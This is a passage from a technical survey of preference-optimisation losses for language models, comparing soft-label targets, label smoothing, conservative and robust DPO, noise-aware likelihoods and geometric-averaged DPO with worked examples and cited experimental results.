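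The uncertainty thus adds a penalty of δ times the absolute gap. For a label p above 0.5, the best gap z now satisfies σ(z) = p − δ if p − δ is still above 0.5, and is zero otherwise. With δ = 0.1, a label of 0.7 gets a gap of 0.41, which a label of 0.6 would get without the penalty, and a label of 0.55 gets a gap of zero. Under VPO, any majority, however thin, leaves a positive gap.

DPO-PRO, the method of Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, uses this kind of worst case with an interval whose width depends on the label. Writing q for the recorded soft label, it allows every p that satisfies

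(p − q)² ≤ ρ · q(1 − q)

where ρ sets the size of the chi-squared ball, as statisticians call this set. The penalty coefficient is therefore √(ρq(1 − q)), cut off where p would leave the range from 0 to 1. The worst p has a simple formula, so the method costs almost nothing to compute. With ρ = 0.1, the largest value tested, every label between 0.35 and 0.65 gets a gap of zero, and the best gap for a label of 0.7 falls from 0.85 to 0.22.

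The square root has the same form as the standard error of a vote share, √(q(1 − q)/n). Setting ρ to 0.1 is like allowing for one standard error in a panel of ten. But Kim, Verma and colleagues use the same ρ for all pairs, so a 7:3 vote and a 70:30 vote get the same penalty. The penalty also vanishes when q is 0 or 1, so a unanimous panel of three, the case that most needs correcting, still has an infinite gap. With ordinary hard labels, DPO-PRO is therefore identical to DPO. To avoid this, Kim, Verma and colleagues suggest first replacing 1 with 1 − ε. One could equally use the VPO target.

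The experiments are less favorable to DPO-PRO than the paper's summary is. Kim, Verma and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Phi-3-mini, on soft labels from a reward model, and added noise by mixing each label with its reversal at a rate α. They measured how often the reward model scored the trained model's answer above the dataset's preferred one. Without noise, the best version of DPO-PRO reached 32.6% and DPO 29.8%. At α = 0.3, DPO was slightly ahead, at 28.2% against 27.8%, and an earlier worst-case method called DrDPO was ahead of both. At α = 0.6, DPO-PRO reached 24.1% and DPO 21.8%.

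DPO-PRO got that last result because it learned less from misleading data. When the reversal rate is above one half, the average label favors the wrong answer, and all labels end up between 0.4 and 0.6. With ρ = 0.1, the best gap for every label is zero, so the loss is lowest if the model doesn't change at all. So the result is weak evidence about how DPO-PRO handles ordinary noise.

### Ties and "slightly better"

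A rater who can answer "tie" or "slightly better" provides more information than one who must pick a winner. Liu, Pan and colleagues formalize this for raters whose answers are right on average, which is their unbiasedness condition. If 80% of people prefer A, a plain vote has a variance of 0.16. If instead 40% of answers are ties, scored 0.5, and 60% are for A, scored 1, the mean is the same but the variance is 0.06, so each answer is as informative as about 2.7 plain votes. Forcing a rater who sees a tie to choose in effect makes the choice random, which adds noise and no information. This example is the most favorable case because it assumes that no rater ever picks B.

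To test the idea, they took a large reward model's probabilities as the truth and drew labels from them on different scales. They then trained smaller reward models on the labels and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs from other sources:

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| With ties | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
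| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding the tie. On pairs from the training distribution, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. The simulated raters satisfied the unbiasedness condition by construction, but human raters may not.

In another experiment, Liu, Pan and colleagues varied the proportion of tied pairs in a training set of fixed size. RewardBench accuracy moved up and down by a point or two with no clear pattern, except when all the pairs were ties and the model learned nothing. The size of the gaps changed far more. Without ties, the Gemma model was wildly overconfident, with a cross-entropy of 6.5 against the true probabilities. Training with a quarter of the pairs tied corrected this and lowered the cross-entropy to 0.6.

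Grades are harder to convert into numbers than ties. *Beyond Binary Preferences* describes three common heuristics. Llama 2's developers tried subtracting a margin of 3, 2, 1 or 0 from the reward gap inside the loss, depending on the grade. HelpSteer2's developers multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1. Others assign soft labels such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. With margins or multipliers, the loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows. With these soft labels, the loss is lowest at a finite gap of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 or 0.62, respectively.

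The alternative in *Beyond Binary Preferences* is to learn the meaning of the grades from the data. It assumes that a rater perceives the reward gap with some random error and that thresholds divide the line of possible gaps into bands, one for each grade. If the band for "slightly better" runs from a to b, the loss for a pair with that grade is

−log[σ(b − z) − σ(a − z)]

With fixed thresholds, this loss is lowest in the middle of the band, at z = (a + b)/2, so the target is finite without anyone choosing a probability. But the highest grade has no upper threshold, so its best gap is still infinite. The thresholds can also grow, and the paper proves that once a model places every training pair in the right band, the solutions are unbounded unless the developer adds a penalty on size. On new data, the trained models predicted the grade to within one level about 85% of the time. Liu, Pan and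 colleagues object to models with extra parameters for ties, arguing that a reward model only needs to rank answers sensibly, not predict ties. That is fair if a developer only wants a ranking, but one who cares about the size of the gap needs some way to determine what the grades mean.

### From scores to probabilities

Many datasets contain a separate score for each answer, often from another language model. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, convert the difference between two scores into a soft label with the Bradley–Terry formula:

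p = σ(γ(s₁ − s₂))

The best reward gap for this label is γ(s₁ − s₂), which is proportional to the score difference, so scores of 10 and 7 are treated the same as scores of 4 and 1. The scaling factor γ sets how much each point of difference adds to the gap. With γ = 0.3, a three-point difference gives a label of 0.71.

Cho and colleagues face the same problem on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated answers from 1 to 10. They raise 2 to the power of each score and treat the results as votes. Apart from the imaginary votes, this is the margin formula with γ fixed at 0.69, because 2^s₁/(2^s₁ + 2^s₂) equals σ(0.69(s₁ − s₂)). With this γ, a difference of three points gives a probability of 0.89.

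We can't tell from the scores which of these is right. Kim, Seo and colleagues choose γ by accuracy on validation data, but accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher reward, so it is a weak guide to the size of the gap. Comparing the labels with real vote shares on a few hundred pairs would be a better test.

### Upvotes are not a panel

VPO's examples of 101:9, 15:14 and 14:9 come from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which contains 385,000 comparisons between Reddit comments. The numbers are the scores of comments on a post about reducing the sugar in recipes. According to the dataset's creators at Stanford, a comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one.

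Readers vote on each comment separately and can upvote both, so 101:9 doesn't mean that 110 people compared two comments and 101 chose the first. A score of 15 can come from 14 upvotes and no downvotes, or from 514 upvotes and 500 downvotes. VPO's formula assumes independent choices between two answers, but these scores aren't counts of such choices. Kim, Seo and colleagues use the same scores but take their difference instead of their ratio. They therefore treat 101 against 9 the same as 1,000 against 908, whereas VPO gives the first pair a label of 0.91 and the second 0.52.

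Scores also depend on exposure, since early comments are seen by more people and so get more votes. The Stanford team allows for this by including a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was posted later, so its lead can't be explained by having been up longer. This makes the direction of the preference more credible but doesn't correct the ratio of the scores. The votes also come from a small fraction of readers, which *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) puts at about 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors.

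Those who do vote can see the current score. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) measured the effect by casting random votes on about 67,500 Reddit comments within an hour of finding them, and comparing these with about 29,000 comments they left alone. A single downvote lowered a comment's final score by 37% on average, not counting the downvote itself. Part of the effect may come from ranking, because Reddit sorts comments by score and by default shows only the top 200. If the leading comment in the 15:14 pair had received a random downvote and lost the average 37%, it would have ended at about 9, and the VPO label would have dropped from 0.52 to 0.40, reversing the preference.

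Votes that influence each other carry less information than independent ones. If every pair of votes has correlation r, then n votes carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. With r = 0.1, 110 votes are equivalent to about nine. Entering that many votes, split in the same proportion, into VPO's formula lowers the label for 101:9 from 0.91 to 0.84 and the gap from 2.32 to 1.69. The correlation on Reddit is unknown and surely varies from post to post.

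The Stanford team warns that the preferences might have been different if the votes had been independent. VPO beat DPO on this dataset, so the scores contain some useful information about the strength of preferences, but even a count in the hundreds is not a precise measurement of it.

### More votes or more pairs?

A developer who can pay for 1,200 votes could collect one vote on each of 1,200 pairs or three votes on each of 400. More pairs are better for estimating something general, such as how often people prefer the longer of two answers. Suppose the true share of people who prefer the longer answer is spread uniformly between 0 and 1 across pairs. With n pairs and k votes on each, the variance of the estimate is (1/12 + 1/(6k))/n. The variance is 1.7 times as high with three votes on each of 400 pairs as with one vote on each of 1,200, because extra votes on a pair reduce only the noise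 within that pair, not the error from variation between pairs.

When new pairs are expensive, it is better to collect more votes on each one. If preparing a pair costs *a* times as much as one vote, the best number of votes per pair in this example is √(2*a*), which is four when *a* = 8. Language models can produce answers cheaply, so *a* is usually small, but it may be large when experts have to write the prompts.

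*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) similarly concludes that, for classification, labelling many examples once is better than labelling few examples repeatedly, as long as the workers' quality is above a threshold. *ActiveLab* (2023) found that relabelling helps more as annotators become noisier. Both papers are about finding the correct answer, though, and someone who wants to learn how divided people are has more reason to collect several votes.

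Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation*, tested this on the same sentence-inference task that Kohli used, keeping the total at 150,000 labels. They replaced 5,000 examples that had one label each with 500 that had ten, and trained on those 500 after the rest. The KL divergence from the human distribution fell from 0.57 to 0.22, and accuracy rose from 58% to 65%. But the examples with ten labels came from the same collection as the test set, unlike the rest of the training data, which may explain part of the gain. In a smaller comparison with 1,000 labels, training on 500 examples with two labels each gave 61.4% accuracy, only slightly better than the 60.2% from 1,000 examples with one label each.

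Kohli kept the number of items fixed and found that extra votes per item quickly lost value. Three votes per item gave 81% of the possible improvement in KL divergence, and ten gave 91%. Identifying which items divide people took more votes, with three giving 51% of the possible improvement, ten giving 74% and twenty giving 89%. Kohli describes how best to split a budget between more items and more votes per item as an open question.

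The closest evidence for preference data is about data quality. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which puts the cost of a human-annotated pair at $0.10 to $0.70, reports that adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small initial set brought almost no improvement. But 290,000 pairs from a carefully curated collection were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open model with 70 billion. These results support spending money on checking labels, but they don't show how much a second or third vote helps, because curation also removes bad pairs.

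A developer can collect more votes for some pairs than for others. *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (2014) treats each item's true vote share as unknown and uses the votes so far to choose which item to label next. Its goal is to get the majority right, so a fourth vote on a 3:0 pair is useless because it can't change the winner. But that vote matters a lot for a soft label, because with c = 1 it moves the best gap from 1.39 to either 1.61 or 0.69.

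Even a developer who plans to collect one vote per pair should collect a second vote on a random sample of pairs. Single votes don't show how often raters agree, and without that rate the developer can't tell whether the label for a single vote should be 0.6 or 0.9.

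## How do label smoothing, conservative DPO and noise-corrected losses differ?

Label smoothing and conservative DPO (cDPO) move hard labels towards an even split. Noise-corrected losses move labels the other way, on the assumption that mistaken votes have already pulled the data towards an even split. Smoothing keeps the reward gap finite but usually makes it too small. Correction recovers the right gap when a pair has many votes, but makes the gap infinite when a pair has only a few, unanimous votes.

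### Label smoothing for two answers

Developers of image classifiers use label smoothing to keep their models from becoming overconfident. It mixes the hard label with a uniform distribution over all K classes. With a smoothing rate of r, the labelled class gets a target of 1 − r + r/K. When there are only two answers, the winner's target is 1 − r/2.

Eric Mitchell, a co-author of DPO, applied the idea to preference pairs in a 2023 note. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, give his cDPO loss as

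−(1 − ε) log σ(z) − ε log σ(−z)

where z is the reward gap in favor of the recorded winner. This is soft cross-entropy with the label 1 − ε for every pair. Since r = 2ε, a smoothing rate of 0.1 means a target of 0.9 in cDPO but 0.95 in the image classifiers' convention.

For an isolated pair, the cDPO loss is lowest when the gap is log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1 and 0.85 for ε = 0.3. If each pair has only one recorded vote, cDPO trains toward the same gap whether 99% of people would choose the preferred response or only 55% would.

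A network that generalises across similar pairs does learn a difference, because it is trained on votes for both sides. For pairs with a vote share of q, it learns a probability of ε + (1 − 2ε)q. At ε = 0.1, this lowers the gap for the 99% pairs from 4.6 to 2.1 and the gap for the 55% pairs from 0.20 to 0.16. The gaps stay in the same order, but the large ones shrink most.

Whether 1 − ε is a sensible target depends on what other data the model is trained on. Suppose one answer in each pair is better and raters pick the wrong one 10% of the time. After a single vote for A, with no other information, the chance that A is better is 90%, which is cDPO's target with ε = 0.1. But if the model trains on a thousand similar pairs, the better answer wins in about 900 of them, so ordinary hard labels already train it to predict 0.9. cDPO adds smoothing on top of this rater noise, which lowers the learned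 probability to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) proves a related result for classifiers that memorise their training data. If most of an example's labels are right, memorising the corrected label leads to fewer errors than memorising the smoothed one. If an example has only a few labels, there is a substantial chance that most of them are wrong, in which case correction reinforces the mistake. The paper therefore presents smoothing as the safe choice for such examples.

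### One pair, four losses

Suppose that 70% of people prefer A to B, but raters click the wrong answer 10% of the time. A's expected vote share is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. Random flips multiply the distance from an even split by 1 − 2ε, here from 0.20 to 0.16. cDPO multiplies it by 0.8 again and lowers the target to 0.628. To recover the true preference probability, one has to divide instead:

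p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε) = (0.66 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.7

Two losses do this, the noise-aware likelihood and robust DPO (rDPO). The table compares them with soft cross-entropy and cDPO, using ε = 0.1 throughout:

| Loss | Fitted probability at a share of 0.66 | Best gap at a share of 0.66 | Best gap for a unanimous pair | Slope for a unanimous pair as the gap grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft cross-entropy | 0.66 | 0.66 | infinite | approaches 0 |
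| cDPO | 0.628 | 0.52 | 2.20 | approaches +0.1 |
| Noise-aware likelihood | 0.70 | 0.85 | infinite | approaches 0 |
| rDPO | 0.70 | 0.85 | infinite | approaches −0.125 |

Label smoothing keeps the reward gap between the two responses bounded, but it biases the model towards indifference between them. Correcting the loss for flipped labels removes this bias, but the gap is then no longer bounded.

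### Building the flips into the model of the rater

The noise-aware likelihood leaves the labels alone and changes the prediction. If a person prefers A with probability σ(z), a recorded vote for A has probability ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z), and the loss for that vote is

−log[ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z)]

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) credits this kind of likelihood to a 1988 paper by Copas. Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017, assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Half of random answers match the rater's real preference by luck, so this corresponds to a flip rate of 5%, and the predicted probability can never exceed 0.95. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a constant rate, even when one clip is far better than the other, whereas the plain Bradley–Terry model predicts almost no mistakes on such pairs. *Multiple latent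 orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses the same formula for choices made by language models, assuming that they choose at random when a choice is difficult.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues derive cDPO from this likelihood. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the cDPO loss is never below the noise-aware loss. At ε = 0.1, the two losses are equal at a gap of 0, but at a gap of 5 the cDPO loss is 0.51 and the noise-aware loss is 0.11. The two losses have different optima because the bound is loosest for confident predictions, which matter most here.

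The noise-aware loss for a single vote also has a ceiling, −log ε, or 2.3 at ε = 0.1. A vote that strongly contradicts the model therefore has little influence on training. This helps when the vote is a mistake, but it slows learning when the model is wrong. The loss is not convex in the gap, so even a simple linear reward model can settle in a poor solution.

The likelihood doesn't prevent memorisation either. With 10% flips, a model that predicts every true winner with certainty has an average loss of 0.33 on the recorded labels, because its predictions contradict the flipped ones. A model that memorises all the recorded labels has a loss of only 0.11. *Label Noise* (2023) proposes keeping the training loss from falling below the minimum that the flip rate implies for a model that hasn't memorised the flipped labels.

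### rDPO: cancelling the flips on average

rDPO keeps the DPO loss but combines its values for the two possible winners. Let ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) be the ordinary loss when the recorded winner is the true one. The aim is to find weights a and b such that aℓ(z) + bℓ(−z) equals the clean loss on average over random flips. This requires

(1 − ε)a + εb = 1 and εa + (1 − ε)b = 0

The solution is a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε), so the rDPO loss is

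[(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)]/(1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.1, the rDPO weights are 1.125 and −0.125. The minus sign is the essential difference from cDPO, and it is easy to omit by mistake. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) prints the rDPO loss with a plus sign and without the division by 1 − 2ε, so the printed formula is the cDPO loss.

The construction is a special case of "backward correction", which *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) gives for any number of classes. The method inverts the matrix of flip probabilities and applies the inverse to the losses. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021) show in *To Smooth or Not?* that when both classes have the same flip rate, backward correction amounts to label smoothing with a negative rate. For ε = 0.1, the rate r is −0.25, and the winner's target is 1.125. The formula still works with a target above 1, which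 is not a probability, because the loss is linear in its label.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues express the difference between DPO, cDPO and rDPO through the weight that each loss gives to a vote, meaning how hard the vote pushes the gap towards the recorded winner. DPO's weight is σ(−z). cDPO subtracts ε from it, and rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε). The noise-aware weight follows from the slope of its loss. At ε = 0.1:

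| Gap in favor of the recorded winner | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Noise-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

rDPO pushes harder than DPO at every gap. If the vote is a mistake, it pushes harder in the wrong direction, but since most votes are right, the extra pushes point the right way on average. The noise-aware likelihood almost ignores a vote when the model is confident of the opposite, and rDPO gives the same vote its largest weight.

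Ray Chowdhury and colleagues object that the noise-aware loss, like the cDPO loss, is biased because its average over random flips differs from the clean DPO loss. This is true of the loss's value, but the objection is much weaker against the noise-aware loss than against cDPO, because with many votes and the correct flip rate, the noise-aware loss is lowest at exactly the true preference probability, as rDPO is.

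The limited evidence slightly favors the noise-aware likelihood. *Label Noise* reports that correcting the prediction generally works a little better in classification than correcting the loss. Luo and colleagues simulated preferences from a known linear reward and flipped 10% to 40% of the labels at random. The distance between the estimated and true reward weights, divided by the length of the true weights, averaged 0.63 for DPO, 0.41 for rDPO and 0.39 for the noise-aware likelihood.

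In the same simulations, the angle between the estimated and true weights was 0.38 radians for both DPO and rDPO, so nearly all of rDPO's advantage came from getting the size of the rewards right. Random flips shrink the gap between two answers' expected shares but don't change which answer has the higher one, as long as the flip rate is below one half.

Neither loss identifies which votes are wrong. Luo and colleagues prove that this is often impossible with a single vote per pair. Suppose we know that 70% of people prefer A and, before seeing a vote, think it equally likely to be genuine or reversed. After we see the vote, our best guess about which it is will still be wrong 30% of the time.

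### When correction overshoots

The corrected target is a probability only if the recorded share lies between ε and 1 − ε. At ε = 0.1, any share of 0.9 or more gives an infinite gap in favor of A. In the example with a true preference of 0.7 and an expected share of 0.66, about a third of three-rater panels will be unanimous. Ten-rater panels will give one answer at least nine votes about 10% of the time, but will be unanimous only 1.6% of the time. Correction therefore produces infinite gaps for pairs with nine-to-one splits, which would have finite gaps without it.

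Most preference datasets have one vote per pair, so each isolated pair gets a target of 1.125. The rDPO loss for such a pair falls by 0.125 for every unit the gap grows, without limit. A gap that can move freely eventually grows in proportion to training time, whereas under ordinary DPO it grows only with the logarithm of training time. A flexible network trained for long enough could therefore produce far larger gaps than under DPO, including on pairs with flipped labels.

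Wei and colleagues show how sensitive the loss is to the assumed flip rate. They used Waveform, a small dataset with two classes, flipped known proportions of the labels, and trained with smoothing rates that correspond to different assumed flip rates. The table gives the resulting average loss:

| Assumed flip rate | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
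| 0.1 | −37 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | −333 | −28 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | −97 | −61,893 | −95 | 0.19 |

The loss stayed close to 0.18, its value on clean data, when the assumed flip rate was right, but became hugely negative when the assumed rate was too high. This would be expected if the model can reduce the loss without limit by making its predictions more extreme. Underestimating the rate did not have this effect, so a low value is safer when a developer is unsure of the rate. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* suggests a similar precaution, mixing the matrix of flip probabilities with one that assumes no flips before inverting the result.

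Overcorrection also distorts the estimates. In simulations by Luo and colleagues with no flipped labels, DPO had an error of 0.16, compared with 0.31 for the noise-aware likelihood and 0.45 for rDPO. The two corrections made the rewards too large because they assumed a positive flip rate.

The right rate is hard to find because vote shares alone don't reveal it. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues recommend tuning it by cross-validation. On Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, they got the best accuracy with a rate of 0.1, but *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that more than 25% of the same data is noisy. The tuned rate is therefore better treated as a training setting than as a measurement of how often raters make mistakes. Both corrections also use one rate for all pairs, although *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025)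 argues that the chance of a mistake depends on the pair.

Smoothing can be useful even when no labels are flipped, because it restrains a model that would otherwise become overconfident. Wei and colleagues give a formula that accounts for both overconfidence and flips. If a cDPO rate of s would work best on clean labels, the best rate on labels with a flip rate of ε is (s − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With s = 0.1 and 10% flips, the two effects cancel and the original hard labels work best. Smoothing works better if fewer labels are flipped, and noise correction works better if more are.

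Their results on Splice, another small dataset, fit this pattern. With clean labels, heavy smoothing (r = 0.8) gave 98.0% accuracy and a strongly negative rate (r = −8) gave 94.3%. With 40% of the labels flipped, heavy smoothing gave 76.0% and the negative rate gave 84.5%. On larger image datasets, training with a negative rate from the start often got stuck in poor solutions, but starting from a model trained with ordinary cross-entropy helped.

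### How much data does noise cost?

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that rDPO can learn a good model from noisy votes. With d parameters, n comparisons and a known flip rate, the shortfall in reward compared with the best model is at most of the order of

(1/(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n)

To match the guarantee for DPO on clean data, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, where ε is the flip rate. This is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

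The proof requires the log-probabilities to be linear in the parameters, up to a normalising constant, and the reference model's answers to cover all the relevant features. It also assumes that the parameters and features are bounded, which keeps the reward gaps finite; the rDPO loss alone does not. The guarantee weakens exponentially as the largest allowed gap grows. For general neural networks, the theorem leaves an error term that more data cannot eliminate. The guarantee therefore supports using rDPO for simple models with controlled gaps, but gives little support for using it on a large network trained on isolated pairs until it has memorised them.

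Im and Li study how well the ordinary losses perform without any correction. They analyse DPO, IPO and SLiC (which uses a hinge loss) after a limited number of training steps, as in normal practice, rather than at the optimum. They assume that prompts fall into two groups with opposite preferences, and that the network represents each group as a cluster of points on a sphere. They measure only whether the model ranks the two answers correctly.

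With enough data and compact clusters that are far enough apart, the error stays close to zero for flip rates up to nearly one half, then rises roughly linearly to 50%. If the clusters are more spread out, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee for rDPO contains the same factor. Flips remove information that no reweighting of the loss can restore.

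They tested the prediction by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on statements that express or reject an attitude, with up to half the labels flipped. Accuracy withstood more flips for "willingness to make acausal trades" than for "desire to remove safety precautions", and the model's representations of the two groups of statements were farther apart for the former. The separation also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separated the groups best and was the most robust to flips, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B was the least robust.

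This result suggests that a developer who only needs the right ranking can often leave random flips uncorrected. It doesn't cover the size of the reward gap, and Im and Li leave noise-robust losses such as rDPO to future work.

Im and Li also study a different kind of noise, in which raters are less reliable on close pairs than on obvious ones. A rater then prefers A with probability σ(z/ω), where a larger ω means more random answers. They find nearly the same guarantee for ranking as with constant flips, but the kind of noise matters a great deal for the size of the gap. With ω = 1.28, a true preference of 0.7 gives a share of 0.66, the same as with 10% flips. But a true preference of 0.99 gives a share of 0.97, compared with 0.89 under the flips. A developer who wrongly assumes 10% flips would turn 0.97 into a target of 1.09, which has no finite optimum. The right correction here is to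 multiply the logit of the share by ω, which keeps every fractional label finite.

### Combining a prior with a flip rate

Smoothing suits pairs with few votes and correction suits pairs with many, so it makes sense to combine them. One way is to keep VPO's prior with c = 1 but update it with the noise-aware likelihood. For 10% flips, this gives:

| Votes | VPO target, no flips assumed | Target with 10% flips assumed |
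|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 3:0 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 10:0 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 66:34 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Allowing for mistakes moves the target closer to an even split for the small panels, because unreliable votes are weaker evidence. It moves the target further from an even split for the large divided panel, where the votes clearly show that the share is 0.66 and mistakes explain part of the dissent. The target never reaches 1, so the gap stays finite. The prior can still overcorrect in a network that generalises across pairs, as it can in VPO.

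### Confidence-aware label smoothing

cDPO uses the same smoothing rate for all pairs. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, ask which rate would be best for each pair. They start from the training gradient. With a single hard label it is right on average but very noisy. With a smoothing rate of 0.5 the noise disappears, and so does all the information, because every target is an even split.

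If a fraction p of raters prefers A, a smoothing rate of 2p(1 − p) minimizes the expected squared error in the gradient. For p = 0.7, this rate is 0.42. Huang, Sharma and Mao also consider the rate that most often makes the gradient exactly right, which is the smaller of p and 1 − p, or 0.3 for p = 0.7. A vote for A then gives the correct target of 0.7, and a vote for B gives a target of 0.3. Their method, confidence-aware label smoothing, builds on the second formula.

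The developer doesn't know p, and most prompts appear only once, so the method estimates the rate from groups of pairs. During training, it sorts pairs into bins by how confident the model is in its predicted winner. It then sets each bin's smoothing rate to the proportion of pairs in which the recorded winner differs from the predicted one. If raters contradict the model in 20% of the pairs in a bin, the target there is 0.8. All bins start with the same rate, which the counts gradually override. The model has already computed the necessary probabilities, so the method adds almost no computation.

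In the ideal case, where the proportion in a bin equals 1 − p for each of its pairs, the optimum can be calculated. A pair with p = 0.7 gets a target of 0.7 in 70% of cases and 0.3 in the other 30%, which averages 0.58. For p above 0.5, the general formula is 1 − 2p + 2p²:

| True preference p | Fitted by cDPO, ε = 0.1 | Fitted by confidence-aware smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.505 |
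| 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 |

Confidence-aware smoothing shrinks the gap for close pairs much more than cDPO does and barely changes it for clear ones. At p = 0.7 it lowers the gap from 0.85 to 0.32, and at p = 1 it does not cap it. It also responds to any disagreement with the model, whether from a mistaken click or a real difference of opinion.

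The bias comes from optimising the gradient for one vote at a time. Over many steps the noise averages out, but the bias does not. If the gradient averages over n similar pairs, the rate that minimises the squared error is

2p(1 − p)/[n(1 − 2p)² + 4p(1 − p)]

For p = 0.7, this falls from 0.42 for a single pair to 0.17 for ten and 0.025 for a hundred. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is hard to extend to larger batches. Heavy smoothing is easier to justify when there is little data relative to the number of parameters. In Huang and colleagues' logistic-regression simulations, with 1,000 training examples and up to 500 parameters, smoothing by the smaller of p and 1 − p gave a lower average test loss than no smoothing. Those simulations used the true p, which is unknown in practice.

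Huang and colleagues also trained two language models, Zephyr-7B and Starchat2-15B, on preference data that included UltraFeedback. GPT-4 and the reward model ArmoRM both preferred answers from models trained with confidence-aware smoothing to answers from models trained with DPO at a constant smoothing rate. For Zephyr-7B, this held for all three starting rates they tried. The experiments support varying the smoothing rate between pairs, but they compare only the quality of the models' answers, so they can't show whether 0.58 is a better target than 0.7.

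## Should a soft label set the target or weight the pair?

A soft label can set a pair's target or its weight. In soft cross-entropy it sets the target, so a label of 0.7 gives a target gap of 0.85. As a weight, a label of 0.95 pushes the gap up harder than a label of 0.7, but neither sets a value at which the gap should stop growing. Geometric DPO (GDPO) uses the label as a weight.

### Averaging the two answers

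Ordinary DPO compares the likelihood of the winner with that of the loser. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, Furuta, Lee and colleagues replace each likelihood with a geometric average of both:

winner: π(A | x)^p · π(B | x)^(1−p)

loser: π(A | x)^(1−p) · π(B | x)^p

They do the same for the reference model. At p = 1 these are the ordinary likelihoods of A and B, and at p = 0.5 they are identical.

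Let a be the log-ratio log(π(A | x)/π₀(A | x)) and b the same quantity for B. The averaged winner has a log-ratio of pa + (1 − p)b, and the averaged loser has (1 − p)a + pb. Subtracting the second from the first leaves (2p − 1)(a − b), and a − b is the log-ratio margin m. With z = βm as before, the GDPO loss is

−log σ((2p − 1)z)

The averages must be divided by a normalising constant to become true probabilities, but this constant depends on the model and takes too much computation to calculate. Furuta and colleagues treat it as fixed and drop it. The derivation is therefore a heuristic, and the case for GDPO has to rest on how the loss behaves.

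*SP²DPO* (2026) argues that β should vary from pair to pair, and GDPO can be read as doing this by replacing β with β(2p − 1). If β is 0.3, a pair with a label of 0.95 has an effective β of 0.27, and a pair with a label of 0.55 has one of 0.03. In DPO, a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference model, so GDPO constrains the model least on the pairs that raters find hardest to tell apart.

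### How hard each loss pushes

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the gap up, measured as minus the slope of the loss. A negative number means the loss pushes the gap down. The push is 1 − σ(z) for DPO, p − σ(z) for soft cross-entropy, and (2p − 1)(1 − σ((2p − 1)z)) for GDPO.

| Gap z | DPO | Soft cross-entropy, p = 0.55 | GDPO, p = 0.55 | Soft cross-entropy, p = 0.95 | GDPO, p = 0.95 |
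|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.33 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.44 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.01 |

At a gap of zero, where DPO training starts, soft cross-entropy and GDPO push equally hard as each other on any given label, and both give close pairs little influence. They differ once the gap has moved. If training on other pairs has raised the gap for a pair labeled 0.55 to 2, soft cross-entropy pulls it back strongly, while GDPO keeps pushing it up a little.

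### Slow growth without a limit

For any label above 0.5, the GDPO loss falls towards zero as the gap grows and never reaches a minimum. *C2-DPO* (2025) attributes the finite optima of IPO and conservative DPO to their soft targets, which keep the KL penalty from vanishing. GDPO doesn't use its soft labels as targets, so for an isolated pair its loss pushes the preference probability towards 1, as ordinary DPO does.

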